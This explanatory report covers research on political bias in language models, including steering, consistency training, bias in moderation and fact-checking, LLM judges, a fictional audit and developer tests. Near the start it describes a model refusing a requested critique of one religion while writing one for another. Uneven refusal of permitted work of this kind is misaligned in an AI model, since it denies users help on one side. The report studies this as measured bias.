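The Slovenian results are the best evidence that the steering directions transfer between languages, because almost every answer remained usable. The liberal result in Turkish is much weaker evidence, since more than half the answers were missing. Gurgurov and colleagues steered only one fairly small model, so the method may work differently in larger ones. Steering also doesn't remove a lean, because the model's parameters stay the same and its original stances return when the steering stops.

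### Training a model to treat both sides alike

The attempts described so far moved a model from one political side towards another. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove what they call covert political bias, which is unequal treatment of comparable subjects from opposing sides in answers that take no open position. A model can show this bias by framing the subjects differently or by giving more help with one than the other.

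In one of their examples, a pair of prompts asks GPT-5.5 for the same criticism of Christianity and of Islam. For Christianity, the model listed ten kinds of harm, from the concealment of abuse to political authoritarianism. For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique that blamed particular laws, extremist movements and interpretations. Either answer might seem reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare them to see the bias.

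The researchers built a test from 50 such pairs, including socialism and capitalism, and Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked why each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, and worded each question five ways, for a total of 1,000 pairs of prompts. An LLM judge gave two scores. For sentiment consistency, it compared the two answers in a pair against a list of 38 techniques, such as hedging only one side's claims. For helpfulness consistency, it rated each answer separately, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the average measures how helpful the model is overall, so a model that helped only one side could still score 50%.

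Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3 14B with GRPO on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad something is, and the reward for these depended on helpfulness alone. The other half simply asked the model to describe a topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A judge placed the new answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between the two and also rated its helpfulness. The reward was the product of two values:

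| Answer | Balance × helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and helpful | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| Unusable | any × 0 | 0 |

A model that avoided slant by evading every question would therefore earn only a third of the maximum reward. The method produces consistency by holding every answer to the same standard. Despite its name, its reward never compares answers about opposing subjects.

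| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's paired requests | 82% | 98% |
| Position among American politicians | −8.1 | −5.0 |

Gemini had judged the answers during training, so the researchers used GPT-5.5 to judge the final test. The gains were also large with three other judges, including Gemini. The improvement held across all five of the test's wordings, two of which closely match the training prompts. Sentiment consistency rose from 12–32% to 52–67%.

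It's less clear how well the training works on new topics, because the training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which probably covers many of the test's subjects. Anthropic's paired requests are better evidence that the effect generalises, because Anthropic wrote them separately and their wording differs considerably.

The last row of the table covers the model's open preferences. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between American policy proposals and placed it on an axis where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Training moved the model towards the middle, but it stayed clearly on the Democratic side and kept more than half of its original lean. A model can therefore become much more even-handed in its writing while still leaning the same way on policy.

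Adding the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its chat product made Claude Opus 4.7's answers more balanced, partly by making them less useful. Its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

Equal treatment is also the wrong goal for some of the pairs. One pair matches systemic racism with rugged individualism. The first is an injustice and the second an ideal, so a model should not give the same kind of answer when asked to explain how good each one is. A perfect score on this test would therefore be a bad sign, and a developer who adopted the method would have to choose the pairs carefully.

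### What "survives fine-tuning" means

Whether a political lean survives fine-tuning depends on the training. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO on ordinary preference data changed stances only modestly. The same method moved Llama and Mistral to either side when the answers in each preference pair took opposing stances. A lean may survive training on unrelated data but change under targeted training, so a claim that it persists should specify what the training examples rewarded.

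Liu and colleagues found that a second round of fine-tuning could erase a political preference created by the first. A political balance created by training may be just as easy to undo, so an office that takes a model trained for even-handedness and fine-tunes it on its own documents would have to test it for bias again.

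## Whether the bias reaches fact-checking, classification and other tasks

Organisations use language models to check claims, remove hateful posts or sort documents more often than to fill in questionnaires. A political lean matters in that work only if it changes the results. Researchers can link a model's stance to its errors only if they know both the stance and the correct result. Few studies measure both, though many find that models make more errors on one political side's material than on the other's.

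### Partisan text and the detection of hate speech

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They started from RoBERTa, a small 2019 language model that fills in missing words and doesn't write text. They made four versions by continuing its pretraining on either left-leaning or right-leaning text, from either news or Reddit forums. They then fine-tuned each version on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech or false political claims. Only the partisan text differed, so any difference between the finished detectors comes from that text or from chance.

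The scores in the table are percentages. The overall scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct labels in each of the two classes.

| | News, left | Reddit, left | News, right | Reddit, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, overall | 88.6 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| Hate speech, overall | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| – against Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
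| – against LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| – against white people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| – against men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The two left-leaning versions beat the two right-leaning ones at detecting hate speech by an average of only 0.4 points overall. They were 1.5 points better on hate speech against Black people and 0.9 points worse on hate speech against white people. These differences partly cancel in the total, so a company that checked only overall accuracy would miss them. Feng and colleagues also conclude that right-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against men, but one right-leaning version had the highest score on this and the other had the lowest.

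The best and worst partisan versions of RoBERTa differed by 2.6 points at detecting false claims. The left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse. For example, both left-leaning versions accepted a false statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices, while both right-leaning versions accepted a false one by Donald Trump about crime. The original RoBERTa labelled both statements correctly.

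These differences remained after fine-tuning on about 77,000 labelled posts for hate speech and 21,000 claims for misinformation. Partisan pretraining can therefore still affect a model after extensive training for a specific task. However, partisan text changes a model's knowledge as well as its stance. A model trained on left-leaning forums has probably seen more discussion of which phrases are racist, which could improve its detection of racism whatever its politics.

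In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) changed the political stance of six newer models without further training, by giving them personas from the extremes of the Political Compass. The models then labelled harmful content, some of it from a hate speech collection that Feng and colleagues had also used. Overall accuracy again hardly changed, but how readily a model called content harmful varied with its persona's politics. On a task about political targets, the models tended to defend their persona's side and play down harm to the other. A persona adds no new knowledge, so this is better evidence that the stance itself matters. But a model that plays an extreme partisan is following an instruction, and its default lean may have a much smaller effect.

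### The same claim in different words

Politicians choose words that favour their side, but a fact-checker should give the same verdict however they word the same fact. Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PolBiX* by replacing one noun in each of a set of German claims with a milder or harsher term, such as "mandatory contributions" for "social contributions". Two annotators checked whether the fact had stayed the same, which left 930 of 3,677 pairs of claims. Five annotators then decided whether the new word moved the claim to the left or the right, and whether either word was judgemental, like "dirt slingers" for coal power plants.

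Six models labelled both versions of each claim true or false. Jakob and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how each factor affected p, the probability that a model called the new version true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

x = β + α₁ × truth of the claim + α₂ × verdict on the original + α₃ × original word judgemental + α₄ × new word judgemental + α₅ × political shift

The shift is −1 for a move to the left, 1 for a move to the right and 0 for neither. The coefficient α₅ therefore measures the effect of political direction with the other factors held constant.

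Judgemental wording affected the chance of a "true" verdict far more than political direction did. Jakob and colleagues ran 33 tests, one for each usable combination of model, prompt and topic area (social, economic or both). A judgemental new word significantly lowered that chance in 32 of them. Political direction had a significant effect in only six, though that is more than the one or so expected by chance.

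The six results, from three models, differ in direction. Llama 4 Maverick favoured left-leaning wording. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social issues but, under a second prompt, right-leaning wording on economic issues. For Llama 3.3 70B, α₅ was −0.23 across all claims, so a word that moved a claim to the right would lower a 50% chance of the model answering "true" to about 44%.

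The second prompt told the models to evaluate the claim objectively and independently of political interpretation. It didn't reduce the effect of judgemental words. In Llama 3.3, the preference for left-leaning wording was no longer significant, but a preference for right-leaning wording appeared on economic claims. Llama 4 Maverick gave no valid answer to 92% of these prompts.

Two features of the data probably exaggerate the contrast between judgement and politics. First, the annotators agreed poorly on political direction, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and such noisy labels make a real effect harder to detect. Second, the annotators had to treat "puppet government" as factually equivalent to "government". A model that labels the "puppet government" version false may be rejecting the accusation in the word "puppet", which is a defensible reading.

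### Who makes the claim and how the system finds evidence

Fact-checking systems often see who posted a claim. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) attributed claims known to be true or false to invented posters with different jobs. After post-training, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters became more suspicious of posters such as line cooks than of executives, by less than one percentage point. None of the seven commercial models doubted lower-status posters more than higher-status ones.

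The same design would work for party membership, but the paper reports no such result. AlDahoul and Zaki mention that Renault and colleagues (2025) found that deployed assistants gave lower accuracy ratings to posts by Republicans. Those data are observational, so the posts may really have been less accurate.

A bias in one step of a fact-checking system doesn't always change the final verdict. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) examined a system in which Llama 3.1 8B writes passages for or against a claim to help find evidence. The model refused to write one kind of passage much more often than the other, declining, for example, to support claims about Trump. The system retrieved quite different documents depending on the passages, but its verdicts stayed stable.

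### One sentence with 1,319 names

Media analysts use sentiment classification to determine whether a text presents a person positively, negatively or neutrally. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles. They used only sentences that stay grammatical and don't become false when the name changes. Seven models classified every combination in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million labels.

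The label should depend on the sentence and not on the name. To measure how far it does, Elbouanani and colleagues compute the entropy of the labels for each sentence and average it over all sentences:

H = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

Here p(label) is the share of names that receive a given label. H is zero if every name gets the same label. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0.47 if 90% of the names get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", and 1 if the names split evenly between two labels.

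None of the 42 combinations of model and language was fully consistent. The models labelled the same sentences more positively with the names of left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians, and more negatively with those of right-wing and far-right politicians. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. In the larger Qwen and Llama models, it was stronger and more similar across languages than in the smaller ones. Larger models also classified the sentences more accurately overall, so choosing a model by its accuracy could mean choosing a more biased one.

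Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, was an exception to the language pattern and showed clear biases in Arabic, Russian and Chinese as well. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest this comes from its training data, much of which was translated from languages such as English.

They then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the political pattern disappeared, the labels became more consistent and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. Small differences remained because the models rated women's names a little higher and Russian and other non-Western names lower.

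Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias. The invented names show that the bias depends on what the models associate with real people, but using them removes associations with a politician's scandals and press coverage as well as with their politics. A model could rate a sentence about a far-right politician lower because most news about that person is negative, even if the model has no leaning on policy. Whether the cause is politics or press coverage, the label is wrong and replacing the names helps.

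### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

*Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) tested whether models predict the votes of politicians from different parties equally well. Its benchmark, EuroParlVote, links about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament to the speakers' recorded votes. A model is given the topic and the speech, then predicts whether the speaker voted for or against. In half of the runs, the prompt also named the speaker's political group. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for two of the five models.

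| Political group | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, group named | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, group named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 75.2 | 77.4 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Greens | 66.2 | 67.6 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| Centre-left | 88.1 | 87.7 | 76.2 | 75.3 |
| Liberals | 88.5 | 89.9 | 80.6 | 85.6 |
| Centre-right | 83.0 | 82.7 | 79.6 | 83.0 |
| Conservatives | 83.8 | 86.9 | 76.1 | 86.9 |
| Far right | 86.1 | 88.6 | 80.4 | 85.0 |

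Yang and colleagues interpret the results as a bias towards the left and centre. The liberals were indeed among the easiest groups to predict, but all five models predicted the far right better than the far left, and four did worst on the Greens. If the models had replaced the speakers' views with a left-wing stance, most of their errors should have been on the right.

The errors that Yang and colleagues examined by hand suggest a different cause. GPT-4o often mistook criticism for opposition. For example, it predicted a vote against from a speaker who called a policy's implementation "disappointing and slow" but wanted to continue with the policy. It also missed irony, and it tended to predict support whenever a speech mentioned climate policy or human rights. The Greens may be hard to predict because they often criticise proposals on their own favourite subjects, either for going too far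 or for not going far enough. The benchmark doesn't measure the models' own stances, so it can't directly test a link between stance and error.

### Errors in LLM judges

An LLM judge is also a classifier, and its errors affect both research on bias and practical work. In *Par-ITA*, Maggini, Fomsgaard and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM judge with human experts. They selected 825 one-sided paragraphs from Italian news, had language models rewrite them neutrally, and corrected the results by hand. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each rewritten paragraph was neutral.

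In the full dataset, the experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.69, but GPT-4o-mini agreed with them at only 0.30 to 0.45. In an earlier trial with text from three models, its agreement with the experts was as low as −0.04. It often labelled paragraphs about COVID, immigration and climate change as partisan when the experts considered them neutral.

At a later stage, the GPT-4o-mini judge made the opposite error and was too lenient. On new rewrites rated from 1 to 5, it mostly gave 3 or more, while the experts gave the lowest scores for subtle slant and invented content. A judge that reacts to sensitive words but misses irony and framing would make both kinds of error. However, the later ratings also covered whether the rewrite kept the original meaning, so the two stages aren't fully comparable.

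Using several judges doesn't necessarily remove bias from the scores. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from different companies, whose scores agreed closely (kappas of 0.84 to 0.91). As a check, the judges scored three prepared texts. The left-leaning one averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5, which is on the left. The judges may share a bias, or the "balanced" text may have leaned slightly left, and one text isn't enough to tell which.

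Such errors can make the tested model look biased when it isn't. Suppose a judge marks 20% of balanced answers about immigration as slanted, but only 5% of balanced answers about taxes. A perfectly balanced model would then seem biased on immigration. When researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, an error that affects all texts equally cancels out. An error that depends on style doesn't cancel out if fine-tuning also changes that style, for example by making the answers more hedged.

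Researchers can check a judge model against human ratings, but correlation, the usual measure, misses a consistent lean in the judge's scores. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three judges correlated at 0.63 with the average rating of three people on 100 answers. Those answers came from the condition in which the judges agreed least, so the correlation may be higher elsewhere. But a judge that rated every text exactly one point further left than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. A useful check therefore also compares the judge's average score with the human average on each topic.

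Tests without a judge avoid the problem. In the name-swap study, a program only has to count how often the label changes, and in EuroParlVote, the real vote is on record. Graham and colleagues' test with two prepared answers needed no judge either. But all these tests use fixed options, so they can't measure the slant of a summary or an essay.

### Where a link to stance exists

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direct link between current models' questionnaire results and their errors. The researchers gave 26 models three political questionnaires, then had the models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. They compared these ratings with published ratings of the news outlets.

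The models recognised far-left articles better than far-right ones, but their questionnaire scores didn't significantly predict their errors. The result closest to significance was the relationship between how culturally progressive a model scored and the gap in its performance between the two extremes (p = 0.066).

This is weak evidence that no link exists. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant. Nearly all the models were also on the libertarian left, and a link is hard to find among models that hardly differ in their politics. The outlet ratings also add noise, because a right-wing newspaper can publish a neutral article. Still, the result does not support the idea that an operator can estimate a model's errors from its questionnaire score.

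The evidence that political bias affects other tasks is strongest for hate speech detection, where both partisan pretraining and political personas changed which content a model classified as harmful. The evidence that bias affects how well models detect false claims from different sources comes only from RoBERTa. The Mistral model that Korver and colleagues trained to lean right also made more factual errors, but perhaps only because its training data was poor. In all these cases, researchers had deliberately changed the model or its instructions, so none of them shows that a current chatbot's default lean causes such errors.

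In sentiment classification, the direction of the errors fits the left-wing lean that models show in questionnaires, but nobody has tested whether models with a stronger lean make more of these errors. The reward models that learned to prefer true statements also came to prefer left-leaning ones, but the researchers didn't test them on a practical task, so it is also unknown whether a stronger lean leads them to make more errors. In open-ended political writing, the stance is part of what users receive, so a lean affects them directly.

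Summarising political documents and sorting letters from constituents remain largely untested for political bias. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the neutrality of political summaries, but only with scores from a single LLM judge, and leaves human expert evaluation to future work. A summary can also be biased by what it omits, which a judge can detect only by comparing the summary with the whole original.

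## Deciding which outputs to trust in politically sensitive uses

An office that wants a model to summarise letters about policing has to test for itself whether the summaries are fair. A model's scores on political questionnaires are a poor guide to its errors in other tasks, and a political lean on one topic often doesn't extend to another. The office therefore has to decide separately for each combination of task and topic whether to trust the model's outputs.

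### Stable lean, stable balance and instability

Testing a topic with many wordings can have three outcomes. The outputs may favour one side by about the same amount whatever the wording (a stable lean), treat both sides alike under every wording (stable balance), or favour different sides depending on the wording (instability).

A central average score can come from consistently balanced texts or from slanted texts that cancel out. Suppose an office scores a tool's texts from −1 (right) to 1 (left) under ten wordings of the same request. One tool scores between −0.05 and 0.05 every time, while another scores 0.6 five times and −0.6 five times. Both average about zero, but every text from the second tool is one-sided. The smallest Gemma model's central score on the Political Compass Test was a real example of unstable answers averaging out.

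A summary score can also hide instability in a model that leans politically. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from the American think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes. The researchers asked each question three times and kept the most frequent answer. Gab's Arya was the most conservative of the seven on the Political Compass Test, yet its answers varied between repetitions on 42.5% of the 80 questions. The researchers acknowledge that their method obscures such inconsistency. The 42.5% figure doesn't show how many answers changed sides and how many only moved from "agree" to "strongly agree".

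For each topic, an audit needs to report at least the average lean and the spread of scores across wordings and repeated runs. A strong lean and a wide spread require different remedies.

### What averaging can repair

Suppose a model rates how favourable news reports are to a government, and an office asks for each rating in several wordings and takes the average. Each rating differs from the correct one by a lean b, which is the same under every wording, and by a random part with standard deviation σ. With n independent wordings,

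expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

The random parts partly cancel in the average, so their contribution shrinks as n grows, but the lean remains because it is in every rating. With b = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 for one wording and 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 for nine. The expected error never falls below 0.04, however many wordings the office adds.

Paraphrases are rarely fully independent. If their random parts correlate at ρ, the second term becomes σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.3, nine wordings reduce the error only to about 0.074, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.067. If all the wordings contain the same loaded term, its effect is part of b, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

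An office can't find the model's lean, b, from nine wordings of one question, because the average rating estimates the correct rating plus b, and the office doesn't know the correct rating. To find b, it needs material with known answers, or pairs of requests that a fair model would treat alike. It could then subtract b from the model's ratings.

Averaging also works only for numbers and labels, not for texts such as briefings. A model that merges nine briefings writes a new text that may have its own slant. In the example above, the error for someone who reads the output for a single wording is 0.13.

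A vote among several models has a similar weakness. Voting helps when the models' errors fall randomly on both sides, but models from different companies share much of their political lean. Suppose three models each take the left-wing side in 70% of cases where a fair model would choose each side equally often, and their choices are otherwise independent. The majority then takes the left-wing side in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of cases, and with nine such models it does so in 90%. Voting makes the results more consistent but also more one-sided. Combining models with opposite leans could work better, but only if the office has measured those leans on the topic in question.

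### A worked audit

The following case is fictional, including all its figures. A regional authority wants a tool that drafts short briefings for members of its assembly on climate policy, policing and asylum. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each topic, staff write 20 matched pairs of requests. The two requests in a pair call for the same kind of briefing on opposite proposals, such as raising the fuel tax and cutting it.
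2. They write each request in five wordings, and people from different parties confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. The tool answers every wording four times, which makes 20 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 800 briefings per topic.
3. An LLM judge works out what share of the arguments in each briefing favours the proposal. Staff recount a sample on every topic, because a judge can make more errors on some topics than on others.
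4. The lean of a pair is the share for the left-wing proposal minus the share for the right-wing one. If 62% of the arguments favour raising the fuel tax and 38% favour cutting it, the lean is 0.24.

A tool that praised every proposal would have a lean of zero, so the authority also looks at the two shares separately. If both were 80%, the briefings would treat left and right equally but still be one-sided in favor of the proposals.

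Before seeing any results, the authority sets its tolerance at 0.10 in either direction, which corresponds to a split of 55% to 45%. A topic counts as balanced if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average lean lies between −0.10 and 0.10, as leaning if the whole interval lies outside that band, and as undecided if the interval crosses an edge of the band. The authority also calculates the standard deviation of the 20 scores for each pair. If these standard deviations average more than 0.20, the topic counts as unstable whatever its average lean.

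Setting the limits in advance prevents the authority from choosing ones that the tool happens to meet. The whole interval has to fit inside the band because, if the authority only checked whether the lean differed significantly from zero, a careless test with five pairs would nearly always find "no significant bias".

The authority calculates the interval from the 20 pair averages, not from the 400 scores. On climate policy the pair averages have a standard deviation of 0.16, so the interval extends 2.09 × 0.16/√20 = 0.07 on each side of the mean. Treating all 400 scores as independent would give about 0.02, which is much too narrow, because the 20 scores for the fuel tax pair give a precise result for the fuel tax but contain almost no information about wind farms.

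| Topic | Average lean | 95% interval | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | 0.24 | 0.17 to 0.31 | 0.12 | Stable lean to the left |
| Policing | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | 0.10 | Stable balance |
| Asylum | 0.00 | −0.09 to 0.09 | 0.40 | Unstable |

Asylum has the most neutral average of any topic, but its individual scores are typically 0.40 away from the average for their pair, which corresponds to a split of 70% to 30% in favour of one side. Four runs of the same wording give similar scores, so this instability comes mainly from the wording rather than from random sampling, and switching off the randomness would not remove it.

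What the authority should do next depends on who sees the briefings.

| Result | An official edits every briefing | Briefings go straight to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Stable balance | Use | Use, with regular spot checks |
| Stable lean | Use, and disclose the lean to the official | Offset the lean and retest, or withhold |
| Instability | Send the official two drafts from different wordings | Withhold |
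| Undecided | Treat as a possible lean and test more pairs | Withhold until further tests settle it |

Disclosure works best if it specifies the topic and direction of the bias. A notice such as "Drafts on climate policy tend to include more arguments for left-wing proposals" is more useful to an official than a general warning that AI can be biased, because it shows what to look for. To offset the lean, the authority could instruct the tool to list an equal number of arguments for each side. This changes the prompt, so the audit has to be repeated with the new instruction, and staff should check that the briefings are still useful.

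When a model's answers on a topic change with the wording of the prompt, an official who sees only one draft can't notice the problem, because each draft may read well. If the official also gets a draft from a differently worded prompt, they can see the disagreement and go back to the original documents.

Some months later, the authority fine-tunes the tool on 300 of its past briefings so that new ones follow the house style. It then repeats the whole audit, because narrow and apparently harmless training data can shift a model's stances on other topics.

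| Topic | Average lean | 95% interval | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.13 | Stable lean to the left |
| Policing | −0.18 | −0.25 to −0.11 | 0.12 | Stable lean to the right |
| Asylum | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 | 0.17 | Undecided |

The tool now has a lean on policing, the only topic on which it was balanced before, even though the average over all three topics has fallen from 0.09 to 0.02. The authority has to stop publishing policing briefings directly until it has corrected the lean.

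Asylum no longer counts as unstable, but its interval extends slightly beyond the tolerance. More paraphrases of the same 20 pairs would narrow the interval only a little. Testing 80 pairs would halve its width, and the topic would then count as balanced if the average stayed at 0.04.

Before blaming the fine-tuning for the shift on policing, the authority should compare the two audits pair by pair and run the original tool again to measure chance variation. A shift of 0.20 is probably real here, but one of 0.03 would not be worth acting on. The same retest is sensible after a change to the model version, the system prompt or the documents the tool searches.

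### The dispute over the baseline

The audit treats equal support for opposing proposals as neutral, which is open to dispute. Suppose a model consistently denies that vaccines cause autism, opposes the death penalty, and predicts that a certain party's tax plan will destroy jobs, even when each question is worded forty different ways. The first answer follows the evidence, and the second expresses a value judgement. The third may reflect training text that contained more criticism of that party. Since all three answers are equally consistent, rewording the questions can't show where each one came from.

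One baseline is balance between parties or sides. Phan and colleagues defend a version of it in which bias means inconsistent treatment, and a strong opinion alone is not a sign of bias. In their example, a person who hates cats isn't biased against cats if that person dislikes all animals equally. On this view, a model may criticise religions harshly if it is equally harsh with all of them. The advantage is that nobody has to decide which side is right.

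But a model can also appear balanced by being equally cautious with everyone. In the tests by Phan and colleagues, such a model would score high on consistent framing but low on helpfulness, so they report both scores. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on consistent framing and 76.3% on helpfulness, so unequal framing was a bigger problem for it than evasion.

Parties are also an uncertain reference point, as one attempt to use them shows. For the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared models' policy recommendations and comments on public figures with speeches in the American Congress. Rozado collected 1,000 two-word terms typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two texts use the terms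 equally often and grows as they differ:

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means that a model's language is closer to that of the Democrats, and every conversational model scored negative. The terms do carry political information, since their frequency in a million news articles from 48 outlets correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias. But Rozado points out that typical Democratic terms, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English. If so, a politically neutral writer would also score below zero. Rozado combines this measure with three others because every method has its own calibration bias.

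Public opinion is a second possible baseline. A public body serves all citizens, and surveys can show what they think even where the parties are further apart than their voters. But majorities can be wrong about facts, and their views change. Published support for this baseline is also thin. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion or another measure of their importance, but that would affect how much each topic counts rather than which answer is neutral.

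Opinion surveys are more useful for deciding which questions need a balanced answer. The critic who repeated the Washington Post test used them this way, dropping questions on which one answer had little support in one of the parties. Even this use is limited, because a question with a clear factual answer can still divide the public.

The third candidate is accuracy. It is one of the two principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum on buying language models. The memorandum requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Rozado also wants accurate content, along with neutrality on "lawful normative views", meaning opinions within the law about what ought to be done.

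In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is true. This seems too strong for a tool that retrieves and cites documents, since a reader can check the citations. But someone still has to decide which sources count as reliable, and that decision can be political too.

It is probably most workable to judge factual claims by their accuracy and value judgments by whether the model treats each side equally, and the memorandum's two principles roughly follow this approach. However, the line between facts and values is hard to draw. Brookings notes that the executive order behind the memorandum lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its examples of ideological bias. Social scientists make testable claims about both. One auditor might check a model's statements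 about them against research, while another might require equal room for both sides, so the same answer could pass one audit and fail the other.

Brookings considers true neutrality unattainable. It cites Stanford researchers who argue that companies should at least approximate it, for example by presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labelling biased answers as non-neutral. But Brookings adds that its own results show clear limits to such measures. If no model can be perfectly neutral, there is good reason to state the baseline openly, but some baselines may still suit a given task better than others.

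To examine its climate result, the authority in the fictional audit could sort the arguments into factual and evaluative ones. If the lean of 0.24 falls to 0.05 once staff set aside factual statements they have checked, most of the lean reflects evidence, and forcing an even split would make the briefings less accurate. If the lean stays near 0.24, the tool favours one side's values, and the authority has good reason to offset it. Staff would also have to look for omissions.

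### Developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish political bias tests that are closer to ordinary use than the Political Compass Test. The companies use different baselines and report their results differently.

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation of political bias covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging in tone from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports about 30% less bias in GPT-5's own answers. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and more on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant.

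The five questions on each topic differ in content as well as tone, so a difference between the answers could come from either. On border policy, the strongly liberal question is why the country funds "racist border militarization", while the strongly conservative one is why it doesn't use the military at the border. OpenAI reports results by tone and by type of bias but not by topic, and results for a single topic would be very imprecise with only five questions.

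OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political ones could show bias, consistent with the estimate. The figure is therefore of little use to an office whose requests are all political.

Anthropic's test contains 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, an average of nine for each of 150 topics. The requests cover nine types of task, such as persuasive essays and humorous stories. A Claude model judges whether the two answers in a pair are equally helpful, and the score is an unweighted average across all pairs. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

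The Claude judge agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar test agreed with each other on 85%. Despite their agreement, the model judges could still share an error. Anthropic also notes that results can vary between runs by more than the published confidence intervals.

Anthropic repeats the test for new models. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The company says the gain in even-handedness came from two types of task, humorous stories that argue a position and requests to persuade the user. It gives no results by topic.

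That omission matters even when the overall score is high. If 98.3% is the share of pairs that passed, about 23 of the 1,350 failed. Those failures would hardly matter if they were spread across the 150 topics. But the overall score would be the same if they all concerned just three topics, and then 23 of the 27 pairs on those topics would have failed.

Brookings criticises both companies' tests for lacking transparency and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can check. The criticism fits OpenAI, which describes its method but publishes only some example questions. It applies less to Anthropic, which has released its questions and its instructions to the judge. An office could download both, add paraphrases, and calculate results for the topics it needs.

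### American procurement rules

The American government requires the language models it buys to be ideologically neutral. The OMB memorandum of December 2025 implements an executive order that President Trump signed that July. Under its second principle, models must be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

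The word "intentionally" makes a violation hard to prove by testing, because an audit can establish that a model leans left on climate policy but not whether the developer wanted it to. Much of the lean that researchers have measured probably comes from training text that nobody chose for its politics. A model that acquired its lean this way may fail to meet the demand for neutral tools without breaking the ban on intentional bias.

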